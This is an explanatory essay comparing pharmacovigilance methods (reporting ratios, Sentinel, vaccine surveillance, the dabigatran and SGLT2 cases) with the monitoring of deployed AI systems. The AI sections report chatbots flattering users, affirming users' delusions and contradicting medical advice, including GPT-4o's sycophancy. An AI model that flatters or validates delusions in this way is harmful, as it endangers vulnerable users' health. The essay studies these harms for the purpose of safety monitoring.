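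The woman, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same illness. If four patients fall ill and each case is reported three times, the database will appear to contain 12 cases. Updated versions of a report share a case number, so analysts can keep the latest and delete the rest, as *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports* describes. Independent reports of the same case don't share a number, so the FDA's reviewers compare clinical details to find them. The agency has also developed software that uses the narratives to suggest likely matches.

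### Deciding whether the drug was to blame

The woman might have fallen ill without the tablet. To judge this, a reviewer considers when the symptoms began, what other illnesses and medicines could explain them, and whether the drug's known action could cause them.

Doctors can get further evidence by stopping the drug (dechallenge) and seeing whether the patient recovers, or by giving it again (rechallenge) and seeing whether the problem returns. Dechallenge is often hard to interpret, because a doctor who stops a drug usually treats the illness as well. Rechallenge is more convincing, but few doctors would risk putting a patient back in intensive care.

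Reviewers then grade the case. One common scale runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two more grades for reports that lack enough information. Roughly, a case is graded no higher than "possible" if another illness or medicine could explain it equally well.

Experts often disagree about these grades. *Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes an FDA study in which three experts graded the same reports. Even after the researchers merged the grades into two groups, "possible" or higher and everything else, all three experts agreed on only 61% of the reports, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

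### Comparing one product's reports with the rest

Reviewers can't read millions of reports closely, so they use statistics to decide where to look. The usual approach is to search for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. Analysts first sort every report in the database into four cells:

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
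|---|---|---|
| On the product of interest | *a* | *b* |
| On all other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. Analysts look more closely if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Some analysts instead require the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1.

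The same calculation would work for AI models. Imagine a database with 200 reports on one model, 12 of which allege that it encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. Of 5,000 reports on all other models, 60 allege the same thing:

PRR = (12/200) ÷ (60/5,000) = 6% ÷ 1.2% = 5

The chi-square statistic is about 29, so this result easily passes all three thresholds. Now suppose a newspaper writes about the problem and 12 more users of the model send in reports of it:

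PRR = (24/212) ÷ (60/5,000) ≈ 9.4

The ratio has almost doubled, although the model has not changed. Unrelated complaints can also lower the ratio. If 200 users had complained about a price rise instead, the 12 original reports would be 12 of 400, and the ratio would fall to 2.5.

The PRR also doesn't measure how likely a user is to suffer the harm. The 12 reports could come from a million users or a hundred million, and the ratio would be 5 in both cases. A harm that every model causes equally often would have a ratio of about 1, so the PRR could miss it in a database that covers only AI models. This is less of a problem in drug databases because they cover thousands of very different products.

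### Odds ratios and small numbers

Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which divides the odds that a report on the product concerns the harm by the same odds for other products:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*)

In the AI example, the ROR before the newspaper story is (12/188) ÷ (60/4,940), or about 5.3. The ROR and PRR are always close when the harm makes up a small share of the reports.

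Both ratios can be very high by chance when there are few reports. If the expected number of reports for some combination of drug and harm is 0.1, a single report is ten times that number. Among tens of thousands of combinations, many will look alarming for this reason.

Bayesian methods reduce the problem by starting from the assumption that a product is unremarkable and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. One of them, the information component (IC), compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the product and the harm were unrelated:

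Expected = (*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

IC = log₂(observed ÷ expected)

An IC of 0 means that the two numbers are equal, and each additional point means that the ratio has doubled. To shrink results from small numbers, analysts commonly add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count:

| Observed | Expected | Simple ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
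| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 12 (the AI example) | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |

Shrinkage removes most of the single report's apparent importance but hardly affects the hundred reports. Analysts usually investigate if the lower end of the 95% interval for the information component (IC) is above 0. Another method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to work out how strongly to shrink each ratio. Its usual threshold is a 90% interval with a lower end of at least 2.

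None of these methods corrects for press coverage, since 12 reports prompted by it count as much as 12 unprompted ones. Cutroneo and colleagues regard disproportionality as a first screening step, after which experts must read the reports. They complain that many academic papers skip the reading and present a high ratio as proof of a risk. Outsiders may find the reading difficult because the FDA publishes its reports' coded fields but withholds the narratives to protect patients. Researchers may have to request the narratives under freedom-of-information law.

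### What television did to reports on an antidepressant

Press coverage has had larger effects than in the invented example. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers ran stories in February and April 2018 about patients who felt worse, and the country's main television news programme covered the subject from September to November.

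MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received about 6 reports of harm a month before any news coverage and 79 a month from September to December. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects are more likely to experience them or to blame ordinary symptoms on the medicine. This is plausible, since the patients had changed medicine the year before. But the reports can't show how many patients developed new symptoms after watching the news and how many already had them and had just learned that they could report them. A regulator that ignored every report prompted by the press would miss some genuine cases.

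### Ketoacidosis and the SGLT2 inhibitors

A few reports can reveal a serious harm if the cases are unusual. SGLT2 inhibitors treat type 2 diabetes by making the kidneys remove sugar through the urine. The first went on sale in the United States in 2013, and doctors soon began to report patients with ketoacidosis. In this condition, which can be fatal without treatment, acids called ketones build up in the blood, usually because the body has too little insulin.

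FDA (2015) issued the first American warning on 15 May, based on 20 cases reported between March 2013 and June 2014. All 20 patients had needed emergency or hospital care. Ketoacidosis normally affects people with type 1 diabetes and comes with very high blood sugar. Most of these patients had type 2, and their blood sugar was only slightly raised when doctors recorded it. This unusual pattern made the illness easy to miss, probably because the drug was lowering the blood sugar that would normally alert a doctor. The pattern also made coincidence a less likely explanation for the reports.

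By that December, FDA (2015) had identified 73 cases. Half of the patients had fallen ill within 43 days of starting the drug or raising the dose. In 53 cases the patient also had another possible trigger for ketoacidosis, such as an infection, dehydration or a change in insulin dose, and 29 reports included none of the laboratory results that would support the diagnosis. The FDA still added a warning to the labels of all the drugs in the class and required the manufacturers to follow up new reports of ketoacidosis for five years.

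Later studies supported the decision. *Nephrology Consultation for Severe SGLT2 Inhibitor-Induced Ketoacidosis in Type 2 Diabetes* cites a large study of people with type 2 diabetes, in which new users of SGLT2 inhibitors had 4.9 cases of ketoacidosis per 1,000 patients per year and new users of another type of diabetes drug had 2.3. In a randomised trial of the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin, the rates were 2.2 on the drug and 0.2 on placebo.

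These results also show why a PRR should not be read as a measure of risk. *Ketoacidosis and SGLT2 Inhibitors* gives a PRR of 7.9 for ketoacidosis with these drugs in FAERS reports from 2014 to 2016. The patient study implies that the drugs roughly doubled the risk, while the trial, which had few cases, implies an elevenfold increase. The two studies agree much better on the number of extra cases the drugs cause, which is what a patient would want to know. That number is about 2 or 3 a year for every 1,000 people who take them, and nobody could have calculated it from the reports alone.

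The doctors who sent in the reports had to recognise an odd case of a familiar illness, suspect the new medicine and take the trouble to write in about it. They could do this without knowing how the drugs were designed.

### How many harms go unreported

Most doctors do not take that trouble. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for drug reactions independently and then checked whether anyone had reported them. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives their main result, that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

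Even dramatic illnesses can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually caused by a drug, makes large areas of skin blister and peel off. Canadian researchers identified 674 episodes over six years, but the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

Regulators can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. In the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so one report could represent anywhere from about 6 cases to 50.

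The gap may have been wider still for the SGLT2 inhibitors. About 1.7 million Americans filled a prescription for one in the year to September 2015. If they took it for an average of six months, the rate from the later patient study implies about 4,200 cases of ketoacidosis:

1,700,000 × 0.5 × 4.9/1,000 ≈ 4,200

The FDA had counted 73 in just over two years. The comparison is rough, because the 4,200 would include cases that would have happened anyway. Still, reports on less than 2% of the cases seem to have been enough to reveal the problem, although they could not have shown how common it was.

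### What happens after a signal

A signal is evidence strong enough to justify investigating a possible new link between a product and a harm. The FDA publishes a list of the potential signals it finds in the reports it receives. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had finished evaluating 413 of them, and 322 of these (78%) had led to action, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

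This does not mean that 78% of the suspicions were correct, because the FDA may add a warning as a precaution. Its staff had also discarded weaker suspicions before publishing the list. The researchers found relevant publications for 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but those publications supported the FDA's decision in only 17 cases. The other decisions may still have been right, since most of the publications were only case reports and the FDA may have had evidence it did not publish. Even so, the agency often acts on suspicions that nobody outside it has confirmed.

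### What a report on an AI system should contain

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, propose a similar system for AI in health care and think most of it would work elsewhere. They want patients, clinicians, hospitals, researchers and developers to be able to report harms. Each report would describe the harm, the version of the AI system, the hardware and software it ran on, how it processed the data, any other systems that influenced its output, the sequence of events and the setting in which people used it. Developers already keep automatic logs, but Balendran and colleagues point out that these often lack the context needed to understand an error.

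A hospital's technical staff could supply most of this. Someone using a chatbot at home could supply the conversation and describe the harm, but would rarely know which version had answered or what hidden instructions it had received. A user who complained about "ChatGPT" a week after the flattering GPT-4o update came out would have been describing a version no longer in use. Only the company could match the complaint to the right version, so outsiders would depend on its private records even if every complaint were public.

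AI reports would have a clear advantage over drug reports because a chat log records exactly what the user and the model wrote, while a patient may forget when a treatment started or how many tablets they took. But a chat log is far more private than a list of medicines. Balendran and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive reports in restricted databases and discussing the rest in public, as software developers do with bugs.

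### Running the model again

Rechallenge, which means giving a patient a suspect drug again, can be dangerous, but a developer can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, usually without harming anyone. Balendran and colleagues propose reproduction tests as the AI counterpart. Investigators would first recreate the exact conditions of the error, then vary them to look for similar errors. They would also remove or replace parts of the system one at a time to find which was responsible. Anthropic did something like this when it restarted Claude partway through a break-in and changed the evidence the model saw.

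Because a model's answers vary, a failure to reproduce an error may mean little. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An investigator who tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the harmful answer:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

By the rule of three, an investigator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of reproducing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. The investigator would also need the original version of the model and the same surrounding software. Without that software, an investigator would probably have missed all three Claude faults of 2025.

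A more basic difference is that rechallenge tests the whole path from the drug to the illness, while a reproduction test covers only the path from the prompt to the answer. If a model again advises a user to stop taking their medicine, the investigator learns that it gives this advice, but not whether the user followed it or fell ill as a result.

### What AI incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The best known collections are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also runs a monitor, which had identified 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014 by the time Balendran and colleagues wrote. These collections draw heavily on news stories, so they contain mostly what journalists found interesting. The New Zealand figures suggest how much this can distort a count.

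*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six matching data fields. The AI Incident Database records who was harmed but has no fields for country or industry, while AIAAIC has less detail on the people harmed. Neither has enough information on causes and context for a thorough analysis. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format of about 30 fields, including the cause of the incident and the name of the application.

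A common format would make the databases easier to combine, but analysts would also need an agreed vocabulary for harms, as drug regulators have in MedDRA. Without one, they could not consistently fill in the four cells of the table used to calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). They would also need a steady flow of reports on ordinary problems, because if a database holds only scandals, they can learn little about a product from the share of its reports that concern a particular harm.

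It is also hard to find out how many people use a product. Ball and colleagues complain that even the FDA lacks accurate data on how many people take each drug, but it could buy pharmacy data showing that 1.7 million people had been prescribed an SGLT2 inhibitor. AI companies sometimes announce their total number of users, but they seldom publish how many people used a given version or how many used it for a particular purpose, such as medical advice or help with a spreadsheet.

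Some harms will never be reported to a database because nobody connects them with AI. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. If it invents a detail and the doctor does not notice, other doctors may copy the detail into later notes. If a patient then gets the wrong treatment, it will look like an ordinary clerical error. With a drug, a doctor who cannot explain a harm can at least see the prescription and suspect the drug.

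### Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

In August 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. The first cases became known mainly through the American press (Augustin, 2025, *KI-assoziierte Psychose*). One was a 56-year-old man from Connecticut with a history of alcohol problems and suicide attempts. His conversations with ChatGPT became increasingly delusional over several months, and the chatbot told him he was right to feel watched.

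Doctors have since published their own cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats show the chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. But he had also taken drugs that can cause psychosis, and his doctors diagnosed a drug-induced illness.

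*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, either of which can contribute to such symptoms. If her parents had not looked at the phone, her doctors might never have heard about the chatbot.

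I think neither case could rank above "possible" on the scale for drug reactions as evidence that a chatbot caused a psychosis, because each patient's psychosis had another plausible cause. There is stronger evidence that the chatbots made existing delusions worse, since they agreed with the patients in the logs. But the illness may partly explain the chats, because someone who is becoming psychotic may spend more and more time with a chatbot after other people stop agreeing with them. Taking the phone away is a form of dechallenge, but patients this ill usually get medical treatment too, so their recovery would not show whether the chatbot had contributed.

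The collected evidence is uneven. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, so doctors have no standard term for recording it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists numbered "cases", but number 21 is an expert commentary and number 22 reviews other research. A drug regulator would not accept either as a report, because neither has an identifiable patient.

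*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the health records of a large American medical system. Of the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700, had a record of chatbot use that had made their symptoms worse. This was most common in people having their first episode. Many of the cases followed the release of GPT-4o, which fits that model's known tendency to flatter its users. However, chatbots were also becoming more popular, and press coverage of the problem may have led more doctors to ask about it. The true figure could be much higher, because cases can go unrecorded when doctors don't ask about chatbot use.

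Researchers have also begun to test the models directly in simulated conversations. GPT-4o did particularly badly in long ones, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional claims. These experiments make it more credible that a patient's choice of chatbot matters. To find out whether real patients would have stayed well without a chatbot, researchers would have to follow people over time and read their chat logs, most of which the companies hold.

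## Counting harm across all users

Spontaneous reports leave out everyone who used a product without trouble, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how often a harm occurs. In active surveillance, researchers search the records of a defined population for harms, so they know how many people used the product and can compare them with similar people who did not.

Suppose 50 of every 100,000 people who take a drug have a heart attack within a year, compared with 40 of every 100,000 similar people who don't take it. The drug may be causing about 10 heart attacks per 100,000 users. Someone who saw only the 50 cases might blame the drug for all of them. But doctors would probably report very few of the 50, because a heart attack in an older patient doesn't look like a drug reaction. Population records include these cases whether or not anyone suspects the drug.

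### One query for many record-holders

American insurers and health-care organisations hold records on their own patients, and nobody holds all of them. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress told the FDA to develop a way of searching such records. The agency began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, which grew into the Sentinel System. A study works roughly as follows, according to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*:

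1. Each organisation converts its records into a shared format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients.
2. Sentinel's operations centre sends every organisation the same program, written to answer the FDA's question.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers.
4. The organisations return their results, and the centre combines them.

Each organisation typically returns totals and keeps patient records behind its own firewall, according to Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that the network covered 500.1 million patient identifiers by 2024. The number of people is probably lower, since someone who changes insurer may get a second identifier.

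Insurers keep these records mainly to pay for care. They show diagnoses and prescriptions, but rarely why a doctor chose one drug over another. They can also miss treatment that a patient never claimed for.

### Checking every week without constant false alarms

Four health-care organisations and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, started the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) in 1990. It now has 13 sites, 11 of which supply patient records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*.

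Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts how the Vaccine Safety Datalink came to check its data every week. In late 1998 American doctors began giving infants Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, reports suggested that it might cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Studies later found that the risk was more than 20 times higher than normal from 3 to 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before its maker withdrew it. In 2003 the Datalink's researchers analysed their old records as if they were arriving week by week, and found the link to intussusception fairly easy to detect.

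Frequent checks create a statistical problem. If researchers accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and made 52 unrelated checks in a year, they would almost certainly get at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

Weekly checks of accumulating data overlap heavily, so the real figure is nearer 30%, but that is still far too high.

The VSD first tried a method that factories use to monitor quality, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses: that the vaccine is harmless, and that it multiplies the risk by some number *r* that the researchers choose in advance. If they observe *c* cases and would expect μ from a harmless vaccine, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is:

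LLR = *c* × ln *r* − μ × (*r* − 1)

A positive LLR favours the higher risk, and a negative one favours no increase. The result depends heavily on the choice of *r*. Suppose researchers expected 100 cases and found 120. Testing for a 20% increase (*r* = 1.2) gives an LLR of about 1.9, while testing for a doubling (*r* = 2) gives about −17. A team that tested only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was harmless. Davis and colleagues found this kind of contradiction with a real childhood vaccine.

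The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem with a method called maxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. That is simply *c*/μ, so when *c* is greater than μ:

LLR = *c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

Before surveillance starts, researchers set a threshold for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) high enough to limit the chance of a false alarm across all the planned checks, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and they expect 10 cases by a certain week. If they find 18, the LLR is about 2.6 and they keep watching, even though 18 cases would be statistically significant in a single test. If they find 20, the LLR is about 3.9 and they have a signal. The calculation assumes that old data stay the same, but hospitals and insurers sometimes correct their records. *Robust Alpha Spending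 for Unstable Data* (2026) addresses this problem.

The weekly checks showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine in a separate injection. Nearly all the seizures came from fever. Officials then recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose. In another case, doctors reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in teenagers who had received the meningitis vaccine Menactra. The VSD found no increase among vaccinated people. The numbers were too small to show whether the vaccine raised the risk, but they helped officials decide to continue vaccinating.

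A comparison group can still mislead. In the VSD's early tests, an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, probably because the health plans were getting better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer.

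### Comparing people with themselves

People who take a medicine often differ from people who don't in ways that the records do not show. Self-controlled designs avoid much of this problem by comparing each person with themselves at different times. Researchers find people who suffered the harm, then count how many cases occurred in a risk period soon after taking the medicine and how many in a control period at another time. If the medicine made no difference, the number of cases in each period should be proportional to its length.

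Suppose 36 children have a seizure within five weeks of a vaccination, 20 of them in the first 7 days and 16 in the following 28:

(20 ÷ 7) ÷ (16 ÷ 28) = 5

The daily rate was five times higher in the first week. The children's genes and family income can't explain this, because each child's genes were the same in both periods and the family's income was much the same.

Katherine Yih and colleagues used a self-controlled design in Mini-Sentinel to study RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine. In 2014 they estimated that the vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses. They had to adjust for age, because an infant's risk of intussusception changes quickly in the first months of life. Self-controlled designs work best for a sudden harm after a brief exposure, and would be of little use for a disease that develops over ten years of treatment.

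### Dabigatran and the flood of bleeding reports

Dabigatran, which Boehringer Ingelheim sells as Pradaxa, prevents clots and strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Like all drugs that prevent clots, it can cause bleeding. In RE-LY, a trial of 18,000 patients, major bleeding was about as common on dabigatran as on warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for over 50 years. The FDA approved dabigatran in October 2010.

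The agency expected some reports of bleeding with dabigatran, but it received them at an unusually high rate, higher than for warfarin (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013, *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*). In 2011 it received more safety reports about dabigatran than about any other drug, according to an NEJM blog. News media asked whether the drug was less safe in ordinary use than in the trial (NEJM Journal Watch).

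In December 2011, the FDA explained why comparing the numbers of reports had limited value. Warfarin was well known to cause bleeding, so few doctors or patients would bother to report another case. People are more likely to report problems with a new drug, especially after publicity. Suppose the two drugs are equally dangerous and each causes 1,000 serious bleeds. If doctors report 1 in 10 of the bleeds on the new drug but only 1 in 100 of those on warfarin, the FDA will receive 100 reports about the new drug and 10 about warfarin. The proportional reporting ratio doesn't correct for this bias either.

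The FDA therefore turned to Mini-Sentinel. It counted people with atrial fibrillation who had started either drug between October 2010 and the end of 2011 and had taken neither in the previous 183 days. Leaving out established users made the comparison fairer, because people who had taken warfarin for years had already shown that they could tolerate it. Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* gives these results:

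| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | About 10,600 | About 43,500 |
| Stomach and gut bleeds | 16 | 160 |
| Rate per 100,000 days of treatment | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain bleeds | 8 | 109 |
| Rate per 100,000 days of treatment | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Both kinds of bleeding were less than half as common on dabigatran. In 2013 the FDA's Ross Southworth and colleagues called the bleeding reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting", according to CardioExchange's *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (2013). They also found no sign in the reports that doctors were using the drug against its instructions.

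However, the dabigatran figures were based on only 24 bleeds, and the analysis did not adjust rigorously for differences between the two groups of patients. If doctors tended to give dabigatran to healthier patients, it would have looked safer than it was.

### What larger studies of dabigatran found

In 2014, FDA published a better comparison, using more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older Americans. It matched patients on the two drugs and adjusted for many differences between them. The rates below are per 1,000 patients per year, the unit that The Hospitalist gives:

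| Outcome | Dabigatran | Warfarin | Adjusted ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major stomach and gut bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 |
| Strokes caused by clots | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 |
| Deaths | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 |

By these figures, 1,000 older patients who took dabigatran for a year instead of warfarin would have about 8 more gut bleeds, 6 fewer bleeds inside the skull and 5 fewer deaths. The FDA still thought the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The reports had exaggerated the danger, but Mini-Sentinel's first analysis had understated the risk of gut bleeding in older people. The FDA suggested that age might explain why the Medicare results differed from that analysis, because all the Medicare patients were over 65, compared with 64% of the dabigatran users in the first analysis. In RE-LY, dabigatran's risk of gut bleeding relative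 to warfarin's had also risen with age.

Other studies disagree about bleeding outside the skull. One study of Medicare patients found major bleeding in 9% of those on dabigatran and 5.9% of those on warfarin (I.M. Matters, *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients*, 2014). A later Sentinel study matched 25,289 patients on each drug and found no difference in bleeding outside the skull (NEJM Journal Watch). All the studies found less bleeding inside the skull on dabigatran, so that result is much more secure.

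The comparison with warfarin matters less now that doctors have newer alternatives. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used Sentinel to compare three of the newer drugs in patients under 65. Patients on dabigatran had a 74% higher risk of clot-related stroke than those on apixaban, with no clear difference in bleeding.

### Searching conversations without reading them

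AI companies hold detailed records of what their users and models write to each other. OpenAI replays such conversations in its deployment simulations to forecast a new model's behaviour, but a company can also use them to count what happens after release. Having staff read millions of private chats would be intrusive as well as slow. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which AI models do most of the reading:

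1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio drops groups that contain too few users.
4. A model arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio identified the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, even though each conversation looked harmless on its own.

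Dropping small groups protects privacy but can hide rare harms, a trade-off Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that Clio can't definitively determine what users intend or directly observe AI's full effects on society, as Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026).

Anthropic has since used Clio to study how people use Claude at work, and has applied similar methods to particular harms. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported searching 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on ratings would probably miss the problem. But the researchers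 measured only the potential for harm, and could not tell how many users had come to believe something false.

### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of mental distress in a given week. The company had about 800 million weekly users that month, which implies the following numbers:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Share of messages |
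|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures count people whose messages contained signs that OpenAI's methods could detect, and they are not diagnoses. Many people who consider suicide never tell a chatbot, and some who mention it to one are writing fiction.

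When a condition is this rare, even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measured such rare conversations could change the results substantially.

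Even perfectly accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because they lack a comparison group. People in distress may turn to a chatbot for help, just as people with atrial fibrillation take dabigatran because they are already at risk of a stroke. A low figure would not show that chatbots are safe either. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is about nine times OpenAI's figure, but the survey covers a whole year and includes people who would not have mentioned their plans to a chatbot.

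A company could learn more by using the self-controlled design to compare the same users before and after an update. It could also give different versions to users at random, which drug regulators can rarely do after approval. If signs of distress then became more common among users of one version, that version would be the likely cause. OpenAI ran such an A/B test on its flattering GPT-4o update, but looked mainly at whether users liked it.

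A random comparison could still mislead. If one version led more people to confide in it, that version would appear to have more distressed users even if it had harmed nobody. The VSD had a similar problem when health plans got better at recording seizures.

### What monitoring still lacks

Rao and colleagues worked on their report, NIST AI 800-4, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the institute's AI centre held three workshops, with more than 250 participants in total, and reviewed 87 papers. The report divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories:

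| Category | Main question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable sets of correct answers to check it against |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
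| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Incident logs can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

In every category, developers lack trusted standards for what to measure and how, and they have few established ways to share information about incidents. They also have little incentive to share it, since doing so can expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. Sentinel, by contrast, can send one query to every organisation because they all keep their data in the same format.

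Human factors came up more among the workshop participants than in the published papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. But the report mostly collects opinions, and the balance of topics depends partly on who attended. The report is a useful list of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test which monitoring methods work.

### Monitoring a capability instead of a task

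Hospitals have usually monitored AI one task at a time. This made sense when each model did a single job, such as predicting sepsis, and hospitals could expect it to get worse as their patients changed. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this approach is poorly suited to language models, because a hospital may use the same model for dozens of tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do. They propose monitoring capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarising or translating.

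In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, write notes from appointments and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out important information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the errors from all three tasks, they discover that the model makes them when its input is too long, and that shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

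Combining tasks makes it easier to tell a real excess of omissions from chance. Suppose staff expect 4 omissions a month in each of three tasks and find 8 in each. Chance alone would produce 8 or more in a given task about 5% of the time, so no single result is very convincing. Across all three tasks, staff would expect 12 and find 24, and chance alone would produce 24 or more only about once in 700 months.

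Combining tasks can also hide a fault. If omissions had doubled from 4 to 8 in the discharge instructions alone, the total would have risen from 12 to 16, which is well within ordinary variation. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that very risky tasks will probably still need their own monitoring, that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, and that hospitals would have to check any AI model they used to grade another model's work. Their example is hypothetical, so the case for the method is based more on logic than on experience.

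They would eventually like hospitals to monitor shared models together. Like Sentinel's partners, the hospitals would not have to pool their patient data, but would need to record their AI use in a standard way.

### What AI logs leave out

Chat logs are much more detailed than insurance claims, which may contain only a diagnosis code. Investigators can also rerun a model to study a fault.

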